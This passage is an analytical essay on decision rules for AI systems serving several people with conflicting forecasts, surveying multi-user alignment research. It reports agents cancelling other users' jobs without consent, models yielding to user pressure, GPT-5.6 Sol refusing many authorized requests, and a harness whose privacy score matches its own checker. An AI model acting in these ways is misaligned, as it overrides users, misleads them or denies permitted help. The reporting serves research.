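w₁ × P₁(o) × EU₁ + w₂ × P₂(o) × EU₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the principals' starting weights and o is everything the agent has observed so far. Pᵢ(o) is the probability that principal i's original belief gave to those observations, given the agent's actions. EUᵢ is the principal's expected utility from now on, using that principal's own updated belief.

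The agent's priorities therefore shift towards the principal whose beliefs better predicted what the agent has seen. This is because, before the agent starts, each principal cares most about the situations they think likely to arise. A policy can raise both principals' expected utility, judged by their own beliefs, by favouring each in the situations they consider more likely than the other does. If the principals have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's theorem.

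Suppose the town gives the coming month a 0.6 chance of being wet and the farmers give it 0.2. After the month ends, the system will choose an act for the following season. Neither group thinks the month's weather is relevant to that season, so both keep their forecasts for it. If the month is wet, the groups' initially equal weights become 3 to 1 in favour of the town, since 0.6 is three times 0.2. If it is dry, they become 2 to 1 in favour of the farmers, since 0.8 is twice 0.4. The table shows the weighted sum of the groups' expected utilities, each calculated with that group's own belief.

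| Weights, town to farmers | HOLD | LOWER | SHARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1, before the month | **122** | 120 | 100 |
| 3 to 1, after a wet month | 198 | **280** | 200 |
| 1 to 2, after a dry month | **206** | 160 | 150 |

The system chooses LOWER after a wet month and HOLD after a dry one. Before the month begins, the town expects 63.2 from this policy and the farmers expect 75.2. If the system instead chose HOLD at random with probability 0.4, the town would still expect 63.2 but the farmers would expect 57.6.

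The farmers gain from replacing the draw with the weather because they are confident the month will be dry. In effect, the two groups have bet on the month's weather, and the winner gets its preferred act. Critch and Russell describe the shift in priorities as a kind of bet-settling and illustrate it with a cake. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Under a policy that gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 they would get from sharing. No agent that keeps fixed weights on their utilities can achieve this.

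But the bet reduces total utility from 40 to 30 whatever the colour of the cake, and leaves one of them with nothing. Alice and Bob agree to it because they want opposite things and each expects to win, as in the duel. This is spurious unanimity, and the agent acts on it because the theorem relies on the full Pareto principle. The cake policy fails the no-betting test, since no shared belief about the colour could make both of them expect more than 20.

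Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so neither bets without knowing the other's view. They also argue that such a policy makes sharing a system more attractive. If two countries cannot agree on how a shared AI system should behave, they may race to build separate ones and neglect safety, which may be worse than accepting a bad bet. This is a good reason to let countries accept such terms voluntarily, but it doesn't justify imposing those terms on residents and farmers who never agreed to bet.

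The shift in weights can also become extreme over time. If the system repeats the exercise and the first five months are all wet, the weights reach 243 to 1 in favour of the town. If the farmers had been certain that the first month would be dry, a single wet month would permanently reduce their weight to zero. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the principals would have to remain willing to uphold the contract after losing, and a group whose interests no longer count has little reason to do so.

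The system can learn from the same evidence without changing how much anyone's interests count. Suppose it first considers the town's and the farmers' forecasts equally likely to be right, both for the month and for the season. After a wet month, it gives the town's forecast a weight of 0.75, and its own probability of a wet season rises from 0.4 to 0.5. HOLD and LOWER then tie at 120. After a second wet month, the probability is 0.56 and LOWER wins by 120 to 114. The farmers' forecast now has less influence, but a point of the farmers' utility counts as much as before. The groups lose the gains they expected from betting, so this approach violates the full Pareto principle.

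### When the system should use its own forecast

An AI system may be able to forecast the season better than any of its stakeholders, but under maximin over beliefs, adding its forecast to the set often makes no difference. If its forecast is 0.3, HOLD stays at 110 and LOWER at 120, because 0.3 is already inside the hull. A forecast outside the hull could only make the system more cautious. To benefit from its accuracy, the system has to replace the stakeholders' forecasts or at least give some of them less weight. Using only its own forecast, it would value HOLD at 140 and choose it.

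AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones on short-term questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that, on a separate test, the models have probably caught up with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

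In the Metaculus results, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals, while a team of the ten best bots almost matched them. Combining every available forecast can therefore be much less accurate than combining only the best ones.

These comparisons are weaker evidence about a single disputed event. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus asks only short-term questions, which limits what the results can show. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point about timing is right. In spring, Metaculus scored 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026. A good average over hundreds of such questions doesn't show that a model's probability for a particular earthquake is right.

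A single outcome also doesn't settle who was right. The town thought a wet season more likely, but the farmers gave it a 20% chance, so a wet season wouldn't refute them. If one of the two forecasts is correct and the chances stay the same from year to year, the evidence would typically take eight or nine seasons to favour the correct forecast by 20 to 1. For an earthquake that strikes about once a century, gathering evidence that strong would take far longer than a lifetime.

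The case for using the system's own forecast is strongest when similar events happen often and the system has a good record of predicting them. This is true of daily inflow to the reservoir, but not of inflow in the first season after a new dam is built in the mountains. The precision needed also depends on the decision. At the reservoir, an error of 0.15 in a forecast of 0.3 would not change the choice, but the same error in a forecast of 0.45 could.

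A system with a good forecasting record may still lack evidence that its stakeholders have. The hydrologist who measured the mountain snow, for example, may have data that no model was given. The system should therefore ask people for their evidence as well as their probabilities, and use it to update its own forecast before deciding whether their forecasts should still count separately.

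## How AI systems now act for several people at once

During training, developers of current AI systems combine many people's ratings into one standard of good behaviour. In deployment, they set rules for whose requests a model should follow when its users disagree. Researchers have trained models with a version of maximin over people, but none of the methods and tests below use maximin over beliefs.

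### Learning from raters who disagree

Developers of chatbots commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The usual reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer y to answer z is

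e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(z)),

where r is an answer's score. The scores are the same for every rater, so this model treats disagreement as random error.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), explains that when raters really disagree, a reward model with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer ranks answers by the chance that a random rater prefers them to a random alternative. This is the Borda rule, a voting method known since the 18th century. It tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. Many developers also keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers, which removes the minority's view before training starts.

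Suppose raters compare HOLD, LOWER and SHARE as recommendations for the reservoir and always pick the one they prefer. Town residents rank LOWER first, SHARE second and HOLD last, and farmers rank them in reverse. With nine residents for every farmer, LOWER beats a random alternative 90% of the time, SHARE 50% and HOLD 10%. With equal numbers of residents and farmers, all three tie at 50%, although SHARE gives the worse-off group at least ten points more than either alternative. The choices show how each group ranks the acts, but not how much it would lose.

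More data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to every rater with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. An egalitarian rule would choose the first answer, but one comparison per rater isn't enough to identify it. Under some conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough.

A rater's choice also doesn't separate what the rater wants from what the rater expects. Someone may prefer LOWER because a flood would ruin them, or because they think a wet season is likely. Training can therefore be misled by spurious unanimity. Both groups at the reservoir preferred the side contract to SHARE alone because each expected to win the bet. In the idealized case above, the reward model scores an answer higher whenever every rater prefers it, so it would score the contract above SHARE alone. Real reward models sometimes rank a unanimous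 favourite lower because one set of parameters has to fit every comparison, but this error doesn't depend on whether the agreement is spurious.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, gave each group of raters its own reward model. They proved that a chatbot trained on one shared reward model must fall short of what a group wants by at least a certain amount, which grows as the group's share of the raters shrinks and its preferences become more distinctive. Their alternative is to choose the policy π, meaning the probabilities with which the chatbot gives each answer, that maximizes

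min over groups u of [average reward rᵤ from π's answers] − β × KL(π, π₀),

where KL(π, π₀) measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting policy π₀, and β sets the penalty for moving.

The groups usually aren't known in advance, so researchers choose how many to look for and start with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its raters' choices, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then finds the group that gets the lowest average reward from the chatbot's current answers, adjusts the chatbot to raise that reward, and checks again which group's reward is lowest.

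In a small experiment with film reviews, 80% of the preference data favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. A single reward model led to long positive reviews, while the max-min method produced short positive ones. But a review can easily be both positive and short, so the two groups' preferences hardly conflicted.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and used GPT-4 to simulate the raters. The table shows, for three pairs of groups, how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers over the original model's when judging by each group's preferences.

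| Training | Pair 1, group A | Pair 1, group B | Pair 2, group A | Pair 2, group B | Pair 3, group A | Pair 3, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal numbers of raters | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| One reward model, ten A raters for each B rater | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

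Compared with the bottom row, the max-min method raised group B's result by 10 to 15 points and group A's slightly. In tests with other ratios of raters, group A's largest loss was about one point. However, the max-min model seems to have learned from equal numbers of A and B raters. If so, the middle row is a fairer comparison, and group B gained only 2 to 8 points over it. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so one answer is worth about two points.

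*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF serves a minority group worse as the group's share of the data shrinks. A rule that protects the group with the lowest reward needs a good estimate of that reward, but small groups supply the least data. The paper proposes learning traits that the groups have in common, so that data from the majority also improves the estimate for the minority.

*APPA* (2026) compared a minimum rule with one that adapts the groups' weights during training. The minimum rule often produced fairly equal results across groups, but the worst-served group did better under adaptive weights. Equality and a high minimum are different goals, since scores of 0.6 for every group are more equal than scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 but have a lower minimum. *Projection Optimization* (2025) places max-min training at one extreme of a family of rules, so developers can also give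 milder priority to whoever does worst. The case against simple averaging still looks sound. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) again finds that averaging disadvantages minorities, though only with controlled data and groups fixed in advance.

MaxMin-RLHF takes the minimum over groups' rewards, not over beliefs about the world. If the rewards matched the expected utilities in the reservoir case, each group's forecast would already be part of its reward, so the algorithm would be using maximin over people and could not apply the town's forecast to the farmers' interests. A chatbot can also answer the same question differently on different occasions, so with no penalty for drifting, the objective would favour the lottery between HOLD and LOWER, which gives each group about 60.5, over SHARE.

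Like any version of maximin over people, the method depends on where each group's zero is set. Raters' choices don't determine the zeros, because the formula for predicting choices uses only the difference between two scores, so someone has to set them separately.

Nash learning from human feedback is also a maximin method, but it takes the minimum over rival policies rather than over people. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the method compares answers directly instead of scoring them, and picks the policy with the highest chance of producing the preferred answer against its strongest rival. If 51% of raters prefer one answer to every alternative, the method, without a penalty for drifting from the original model, gives that answer every time and does not protect the other 49%.

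### Measuring who gains and who loses

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) developed a way to calculate how any method of merging preferences affects each person. They describe each option by a list of features and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. In kidney allocation, for example, the features include how long a patient has waited and how many years of life the patient would gain.

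Suppose a system has to choose between two options many times. Write α for the features of the first option minus those of the second, and q for the probability that the system picks the first. The system's impact is

ψ = the average of (q − ½) × α over all its decisions,

and person n's welfare is θₙ · ψ, which means multiplying each entry of ψ by the weight that person n gives to that feature and adding up the results. Welfare of zero is what the person would get if the system tossed a coin every time.

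A planner can then maximize total welfare subject to a floor, for instance that nobody does worse than under coin tosses. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. At the reservoir, a planner that weights the groups' expected utilities equally chooses HOLD, which gives the town only 38. If both groups must get about 60.5, the planner has to use the lottery between HOLD and LOWER. Raising the town's weight by about 5% makes those two acts tie, so the lottery is also optimal under the adjusted weights.

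If the floor is set at the highest level everyone can reach, the method applies maximin over people. It breaks ties by total welfare, whereas leximin breaks them by the welfare of the next worst-off person. If two acts give three people welfare levels of (50, 50, 90) and (50, 60, 70), the method selects the first and leximin the second.

Under the paper's assumptions, a model trained with ordinary RLHF also has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as picking a random rater for each question and following that person's choice. Each rater's influence on a question is therefore their share of its ratings. If raters always choose the option they prefer, none of them can gain by lying. But the rule ignores how strongly people feel, so it can do very badly when a few people have a great deal at stake and most slightly prefer the other option.

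Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the framework to real choices in four areas. The table shows how far total welfare falls below the maximum when the system follows the preferences of one person, picked at random with equal odds for everyone.

| Decisions | Loss of total welfare |
|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 26.0% |
| Which recipient should get donated food | 31.0% |
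| Whom a vehicle should spare in a trolley problem | 41.8% |

These losses come from following a random person rather than from maximin. They were largest in the trolley problems, where people often wanted opposite things. In the kidney and food decisions, people mostly agreed on which features counted in an option's favour but disagreed about how much they counted.

The study tested welfare floors on the chatbot data from 2,387 raters. Maximizing total welfare, ordinary RLHF and following a random person each left some raters worse off than coin tosses would have. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of this loss came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet, and nearly everyone else would have gained without those people in the data set. Giving priority to the worst off can therefore lower average welfare substantially in practice as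 well as in constructed examples.

Assuming that utility is a simple weighted sum seems to matter little here. When the researchers allowed more complicated utilities, this assumption reduced welfare by at most 4%. The larger limitation for conflicting forecasts is that the options came with stated features, so two people could disagree about how much a year of waiting should count, but not about how long the patient had waited.

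Whoever sets the floors and weights has considerable power. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that RLHF already sets weights implicitly through the choice of who rates the answers. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues observe that a few people usually make the important design choices centrally. They propose making decisions collectively at every stage of development and setting the weights democratically, for instance through a council that takes expert advice.

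### One model with several users

Once a model is deployed, several people may give it instructions in the same conversation or project. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the model's task as choosing an act a to maximize

Σ wᵢ × Uᵢ(a), with a limited to permitted acts,

where Uᵢ is user i's utility and wᵢ is a priority weight that someone else has set. An act is not permitted if it reveals private information to an unauthorized user, or if it satisfies a lower-ranked request at the expense of a conflicting higher-ranked one. The formula is a weighted sum with constraints and contains no minimum over people or beliefs.

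Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, has three tasks with simulated users:

- **Conflicting instructions.** A chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it. The model has to follow the higher authority, then carry out the accepted requests correctly.
- **Access control.** The model holds confidential data, such as salaries. It has to help authorized users and refuse the rest, some of whom pressure it or falsely claim to have permission.
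- **Scheduling.** The model has to find a meeting time that suits everyone who must attend, often by asking for missing information. Users have equal weights.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models. The scores below are out of 100.

| Model | Choosing which requests to follow | Carrying them out | Keeping data private | Helping authorized users | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
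| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

The models in the table were good at identifying whose request took priority, but all except GLM-5.3 scored lower on carrying out the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2% of instructions correctly when users' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. Its privacy score was near-perfect, but it also refused many requests from people entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of conversation.

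Scheduling was the hardest task, even though it looks the simplest because everyone has equal weight. In a separate test of four older models, Yang and colleagues had a single organizer speak for all the participants without changing their constraints, and success rose by 15 to 32 points. Much of the difficulty therefore came from keeping track of several people, which a planner has to do before it can apply any rule for weighing their interests.

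*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) enforces the rules with ordinary software around the model. It looks up what each user may see and whose goals come first. It then runs a separate copy of the model for each user, so that one user's messages can't influence another's answer, and checks every answer before sending it.

The system scored a perfect 1.000 for privacy on Muses-Bench with each of the four models tested. This result is weaker than it looks because the system's final check searches for the same restricted text as the scoring program. The check guarantees a perfect score but could miss a paraphrase. Accuracy under conflicting instructions, which counts only the highest-ranked users, also improved, from 31% to 78% for the GPT model and from 87% to 97% for DeepSeek. The average per-user score stayed below 18% for every model, because serving the top-ranked users often means rejecting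 everyone else's requests. A maximin planner would consider first the users whose requests the system rejected.

### One agent for each user

Another approach is to give each person their own agent and let the agents negotiate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this with a single coordinator serving everyone, in 77 scenarios where users competed for a shared resource. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other.

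| Setting | Measure | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue for code changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients at a full clinic, each giving all the facts in one call | Patients handled successfully | 83% | 71% |
| The same clinic, with facts spread over several calls | Patients handled successfully | 85% | 70% |

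In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. The message with the request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered without reading it. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages made 73% of the previously failed Opus 5 runs succeed.

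Separate agents can do much better when given suitable instructions. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams reached 95% when the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. Teams that shared a computing budget also did better with a lead agent. But users in these experiments had neither the instructions nor a lead agent by default, and people whose agents meet by chance may not have them either.

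In the clinic, how the facts are distributed can matter even when users don't disagree about probabilities. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team handled 93% of patients successfully when each caller gave all the facts at once, close to the coordinator's 97%. When the facts were scattered, the team fell to 57% and the coordinator only to 93%. As with the engineers and the faulty pump, each agent could lack a fact that another had. But pooling the facts isn't always enough. In 80% of the scattered cases that the Opus 5 team missed, some agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end.

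The budget scores measure total value, so they don't show how the worst-off user fared. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs where this happened usually had higher scores than other runs of the same scenario. An agent can therefore increase the total by making someone worse off without their agreement.

### Ranked authority and anonymity

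AI companies' published rules also rank sources of instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, an earlier version set out a chain of command that put platform rules first, then developers' instructions, then users' requests.

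Such a ranking is designed to violate anonymity of people. If the chief executive and the engineer in Muses-Bench swap positions, the right answer changes. Leximin also considers people in order, but it starts with whoever is worst off under each act. If the town had authority over the farmers, a system that ranked by authority would choose LOWER, and the farmers' interests would matter only when the town was indifferent.

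The two approaches can be combined. Authority can rule out some acts, as a legal right to water might, and an anonymous rule can then choose among the rest. Ranking platforms above developers and developers above users doesn't settle a conflict between two users, so if the town and the farmers are both users, the system still needs another rule. Yang and colleagues say that the fixed hierarchy in their benchmark isn't a recommendation, and that using seniority alone could entrench existing inequalities of power.

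A model may also favour senior people without being told to. In one test, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to users with junior job titles and told the models that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points. A developer who wants a system to treat people anonymously would need to check for this, for example by swapping job titles and seeing whether the system's choice changes.

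### Conflicting forecasts and attitudes to ambiguity

The users in these experiments want conflicting things, have different levels of authority or hold different information. They do not give the system different probabilities for the same event, so the results don't show which rule a model would follow if they did. The weights in Muses-Bench also stay fixed whatever happens, whereas under Critch and Russell's theorem they would shift towards users whose forecasts proved accurate.

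In the urn experiment described earlier, most of the models in *Sparks of Rationality* almost always bet on the urn with a known mix. But when the researchers altered the models to act as if they were sad, Qwen3-4B and a version of Olmo3-7B became less averse to the unknown urn. A planner's caution about floods shouldn't depend on anything like a mood, which is a reason to specify the set of beliefs and the decision rule explicitly.

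The urn choices also reveal little about how cautious a model is. Someone who uses maxmin expected utility prefers the known urn whether they think the chance of red in the other urn is between 0.49 and 0.51 or anywhere from 0 to 1. But at the reservoir, maximin over beliefs would lead to HOLD if the chance of a wet season ranged from 0.39 to 0.41, and to LOWER if it ranged from 0 to 1. To measure a model's caution, researchers would have to vary the mix in the known urn and find where the model switches urns.

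Researchers could use the reservoir table to test how a model handles conflicting forecasts. With equal weights, averaging the forecasts selects HOLD, maximin over beliefs selects LOWER, and maximin over people selects SHARE. A model might pick SHARE just because it sounds fair, so one choice wouldn't identify its rule. Researchers could check by swapping the two groups' forecasts. Maximin over people would now select HOLD, so a model that still chose SHARE would not be judging each group's prospects by that group's own forecast.

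## The case for a maximin default, premise by premise

A default is the rule an AI system uses when instructions, law and evidence do not settle what it should do. Anyone with the authority to instruct the system can replace the default.

Chatbots already have simple defaults. The October 2025 Model Spec describes its defaults as helpful in many cases but not right for every user or context (OpenAI, 2025). *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October 2026 revision, calls for models to use judgment where no instruction covers a case, while still respecting what people intend and accepting their supervision. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A developer might propose maximin for one such case, in which people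 with equal authority give conflicting forecasts.

### Six premises

The best argument for that proposal has six premises:

1. The system must act now.
2. It cannot ask anyone or learn anything more first.
3. The beliefs it admits, meaning those it takes into account, are sincere and reasonable.
4. A bad outcome would be grave or irreversible.
5. In such cases, the system should judge each act by the admitted belief that is least favourable to it.
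6. The system should also put those who fare worst first.

In the reservoir example, the first five premises lead to maximin over beliefs, which selects LOWER. When the sixth premise is added, the system considers how each group fares under the belief least favourable to that group, and selects SHARE.

Priority for the worst off doesn't follow from the other five premises. At the reservoir, it changes the choice from LOWER to SHARE even when both groups accept the town's forecast and there is nothing to be cautious about. Both groups value the regional grant equally, so neither fares worse than the other and priority has no effect, but caution still makes the system bet on the draw rather than on a wet season. A developer can therefore accept either premise and reject the other.

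### Acting now, without asking

Instead of making a final choice, a system can often ask, wait, take a reversible step, or show people where they disagree.

Suppose a snow survey next week will reveal whether the season will be wet, and waiting for it lowers the total by 5 points. The system can then choose LOWER if the season will be wet and HOLD if it will be dry, for a total of 115 or 165 after that loss. Under the town's forecast, the expected total is 135 for waiting and 120 for the best immediate act. Under the farmers' forecast, it is 155 for waiting and 150 for the best immediate act. Waiting is better under both forecasts, so the system doesn't need a rule for conflicting beliefs. This holds as long as the loss from waiting is less than 10 points. A real survey would be less conclusive, so the system should accept only a smaller loss.

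In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study an assistant that can act, leave the decision to a human or do nothing. They prove that when the human sometimes makes mistakes, the assistant will remain under human supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the human wants. They also show that people forced to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational, because they may choose differently next time. A system that consults its stakeholders should therefore let them say they can't decide.

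*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that AI systems should show users where reasonable people disagree. A system should state the limits of any view it gives, point out conflicts between views, and change its position only for good reasons. At the reservoir, the system could tell each group the other's forecast and explain that the choice between HOLD and LOWER depends on whether a wet season is more likely than not.

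Models may not do this reliably. Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user makes a disputed claim and then insists on it without new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of 100. Annotators judged that Claude had a good reason in 18% of the cases where it changed its position, and that it had given in to pressure in 49%. A system that talked to the town and the farmers separately could end up agreeing with both.

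The study was small, its conversations were designed to pressure the models, and developers have since released newer models. Both models did best on factual questions, which is encouraging for disputes about the weather. A developer could reduce the risk by having the system send both groups the same written statement.

In an emergency, such as a storm in the middle of the night, there may be no time to consult the stakeholders. But developers write a default long before then, when they can still ask the stakeholders which rule they would want. Urgency is a reason to have a rule ready, but it doesn't favor maximin over other rules.

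### Beliefs that people misreport

Under maximin over beliefs, a stakeholder can change the system's choice by reporting an extreme belief. Suppose the town believes the probability of a wet season is 0.3. If it reports 0.3, HOLD is worth 140 and the system chooses it. But the town expects 59 from HOLD and would get 80 from LOWER. If it reports 0.51 instead, HOLD is worth 119 and the system chooses LOWER. The farmers then get 40 instead of the 84 they expected from HOLD. No forecast they report can make the system choose HOLD, because it evaluates HOLD using whichever forecast is worst for that option.

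Averaging is open to exaggeration too, but if the farmers honestly reported 0.2, the town would have to report more than 0.8 to change the choice. The farmers could also exaggerate in response, producing a tie by reporting 0 even if the town reported 1. Maximin gives an advantage to whoever prefers a safe act, because an exaggerated forecast can make a risky act look worse but not better.

Benavoli and colleagues find that the human in their model has no incentive to lie, but their assistant serves only that person. The town and the farmers want different things from the same system, so each may gain by misleading it.

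One remedy is a proper scoring rule, which rewards forecasters in such a way that they expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. For example, the system could pay

K × [1 − (o − r)²],

where r is the reported probability of a wet season, o is 1 if the season is wet and 0 if it is dry, and K sets the size of the payment. Someone whose true belief is p expects to lose K × (r − p)² by reporting r. To get LOWER, the town has to report slightly more than 0.5 when it believes 0.3, which costs it about 0.04 × K. It gains 21 points from the change, so K would have to be about 525 to deter it. That is more than four times the total utility of LOWER. Small payments are therefore unlikely to keep people honest when the decision itself matters much more to them.

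The rule also can't reward anyone until the outcome is known, so it is little use for an earthquake that may be decades away. And it requires a single number even from people who don't have one. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that someone who is completely ignorant should respond to a proper scoring rule by giving every listed possibility the same probability. Such a person would give a wet season probability one half if the choices were "wet" and "dry", but one third if they were "wet", "normal" and "dry". Nehring considers this a reasonable response to ignorance, but the system would treat the answer as a forecast even though it depends on how the question is worded.

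The system could instead require evidence, such as gauge readings or snow surveys, before it admits a belief. That would stop the town from simply announcing 0.51. But a town with twenty rain gauges could submit readings from the three wettest, and farmers who can't afford a hydrologist may know the river well without having any records. Someone would also have to judge the evidence. Even a perfect test of sincerity wouldn't prevent one person's sincere but extreme belief from outweighing everyone else's.

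### Grave outcomes and doing nothing

Maximin gives no special status to inaction, though people often associate caution with leaving things as they are. Suppose a crack appears in the dam. The system can LEAVE the gates shut or OPEN them, which would flood crops worth 100. A collapse of either the dam or the riverbank would be irreversible and add a loss of 1,000.

One engineer thinks the dam has a 30% chance of collapsing if the gates stay shut, and that opening them is safe for the dam and the bank. A second engineer thinks the crack is harmless but that a sudden drop in the water level has a 10% chance of bringing down the bank. LEAVE has an expected loss of 300 according to the first engineer and 0 according to the second. For OPEN, the figures are 100 and 200. A system using maximin over beliefs compares the worst expected loss for each option, 300 for LEAVE and 200 for OPEN, and opens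 the gates. If the second engineer instead put the chance of the bank collapsing at 40%, OPEN's worst expected loss would be 500, and the system would leave the gates shut.

Reversibility can also favour a different act from maximin. At the reservoir, the system can't recover released water, but it can still lower a full reservoir until the storms arrive. Reversibility therefore favours holding the water for now, although maximin over beliefs selects LOWER. The reservoir table doesn't show this because HOLD there means holding the water for the whole season.

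A defender of maximin can reply that the table should include plans, such as holding the water until a storm is forecast and then lowering the reservoir. This correction is sensible, but it turns one decision into a series of decisions, and maximin over beliefs has trouble with those.

### The three-colour urn

Another of Ellsberg's urns holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Suppose each bet pays 100 if it wins, and the chooser treats every mix as possible and uses maxmin expected utility. The table shows each bet's lowest expected utility.

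| Bet | Before any news | After learning the ball is not yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Red | **33** | **33** |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 33 | 33 |
| Black or yellow | **67** | 0 |

At first, the chooser prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", because exactly 60 balls are black or yellow, while as few as 30 may be red or yellow. Then the chooser learns that the ball isn't yellow. If all 60 unknown balls are black, red still has a one-third chance. If all 60 are yellow, the ball must be red, so black has no chance. The lowest expected utility is now 33 for red and 0 for black, so the chooser prefers red. But both original bets would have paid on yellow, so ruling out yellow seems to give no reason to switch.

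A group's disagreement can cause the same reversal. Suppose everyone gives a dry season a one-third chance, but the town is sure that any storms would come early and the farmers are sure they would come late. The reservoir has insurance against late storms, and the system must add cover for either early storms or a dry season. Both groups would benefit equally from a payout. At first the system plans to cover early storms, because the reservoir would then be insured against any wet season, to which everyone gives a two-thirds chance. If the system then learns that no storms will come late, the farmers' belief implies a dry season. Cover for early storms is worthless under that belief, so the system switches to covering a dry season.

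Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that such reversals show that ambiguity aversion is a mistake. An agent that doesn't foresee its change of mind can end up with a certain loss compared with another option it had. Suppose it can have a "red or yellow" ticket for free, or pay one point for a ticket that pays on yellow and lets it choose red or black later. It pays the point, intending to choose black. If it then learns that the ball isn't yellow, it chooses red instead. Whatever colour the ball is, it ends up with the free ticket's prize minus one point.

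An agent that does foresee the change will try to avoid the news. It values the bet at 67 if it can choose black immediately, but at 33 if it hears about yellow first, so it would give up as much as 33 points to remain ignorant. This is a serious problem for a default that is supposed to apply only when the system can't learn more, because the rule itself can give the system a reason to avoid learning.

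### Ways to keep to a plan

A developer could program the system to stick to its original plan, but then its choices can depend on costs it can no longer recover. Suppose the system has a ticket that lets it choose red or black after hearing whether the ball is yellow, and for 30 points it can make the ticket pay on yellow too. It plans to choose black if it pays the 30 points and red if it doesn't. When it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it faces the same choice in both cases, but it chooses black only if it has paid.

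Al-Najjar and Weinstein discuss a proposal by Hanany and Klibanoff that makes such plans consistent by dropping the beliefs that would lead the agent to abandon them. An agent that had paid would ignore the possibility that fewer than 15 balls are black, while an agent that had heard the same news but hadn't paid would still consider it. The agent's beliefs would depend on its plan as well as its evidence.

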